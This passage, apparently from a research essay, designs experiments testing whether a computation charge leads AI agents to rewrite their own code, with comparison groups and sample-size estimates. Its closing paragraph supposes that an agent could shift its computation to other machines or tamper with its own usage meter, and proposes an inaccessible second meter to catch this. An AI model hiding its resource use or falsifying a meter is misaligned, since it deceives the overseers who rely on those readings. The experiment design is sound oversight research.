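That is 8 searches at a price of 0.01 and 15 at a price of 0.04. An agent that invested equally often at every price and workload would probably be following a habit, such as a preference for tidy or efficient code picked up in training.

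Three comparison groups would help to show whether the charge itself leads agents to rewrite their code. One would face no charge, one would be charged but unable to rewrite its code, and one could rewrite its code without paying for the computation used in rewriting. If the charge is the cause, agents in the third group should rewrite their code most readily, and more readily at higher prices.

To measure mildness, the experimenters would have to record which plans the agent accepted as well as how much it computed. In the rebound example, at a price of 0.01, the first rewrite raised the stopping threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. That should double the share of searches ending in a plan worth more than 0.999, from 1 in 400 to 1 in 200, but detecting that increase with 80% probability would require more than 9,000 searches in each condition. A cutoff of 0.95 would make the test practical, because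 the share of searches ending above it should rise from 12.5% to 25%, and about 150 searches in each condition would be enough to detect that.

The experimenters would also need a second meter that the agent couldn't access, covering every machine and model the agent could use. If only the agent's own meter showed a drop in computation, the agent would have moved its computation elsewhere or altered the reading.
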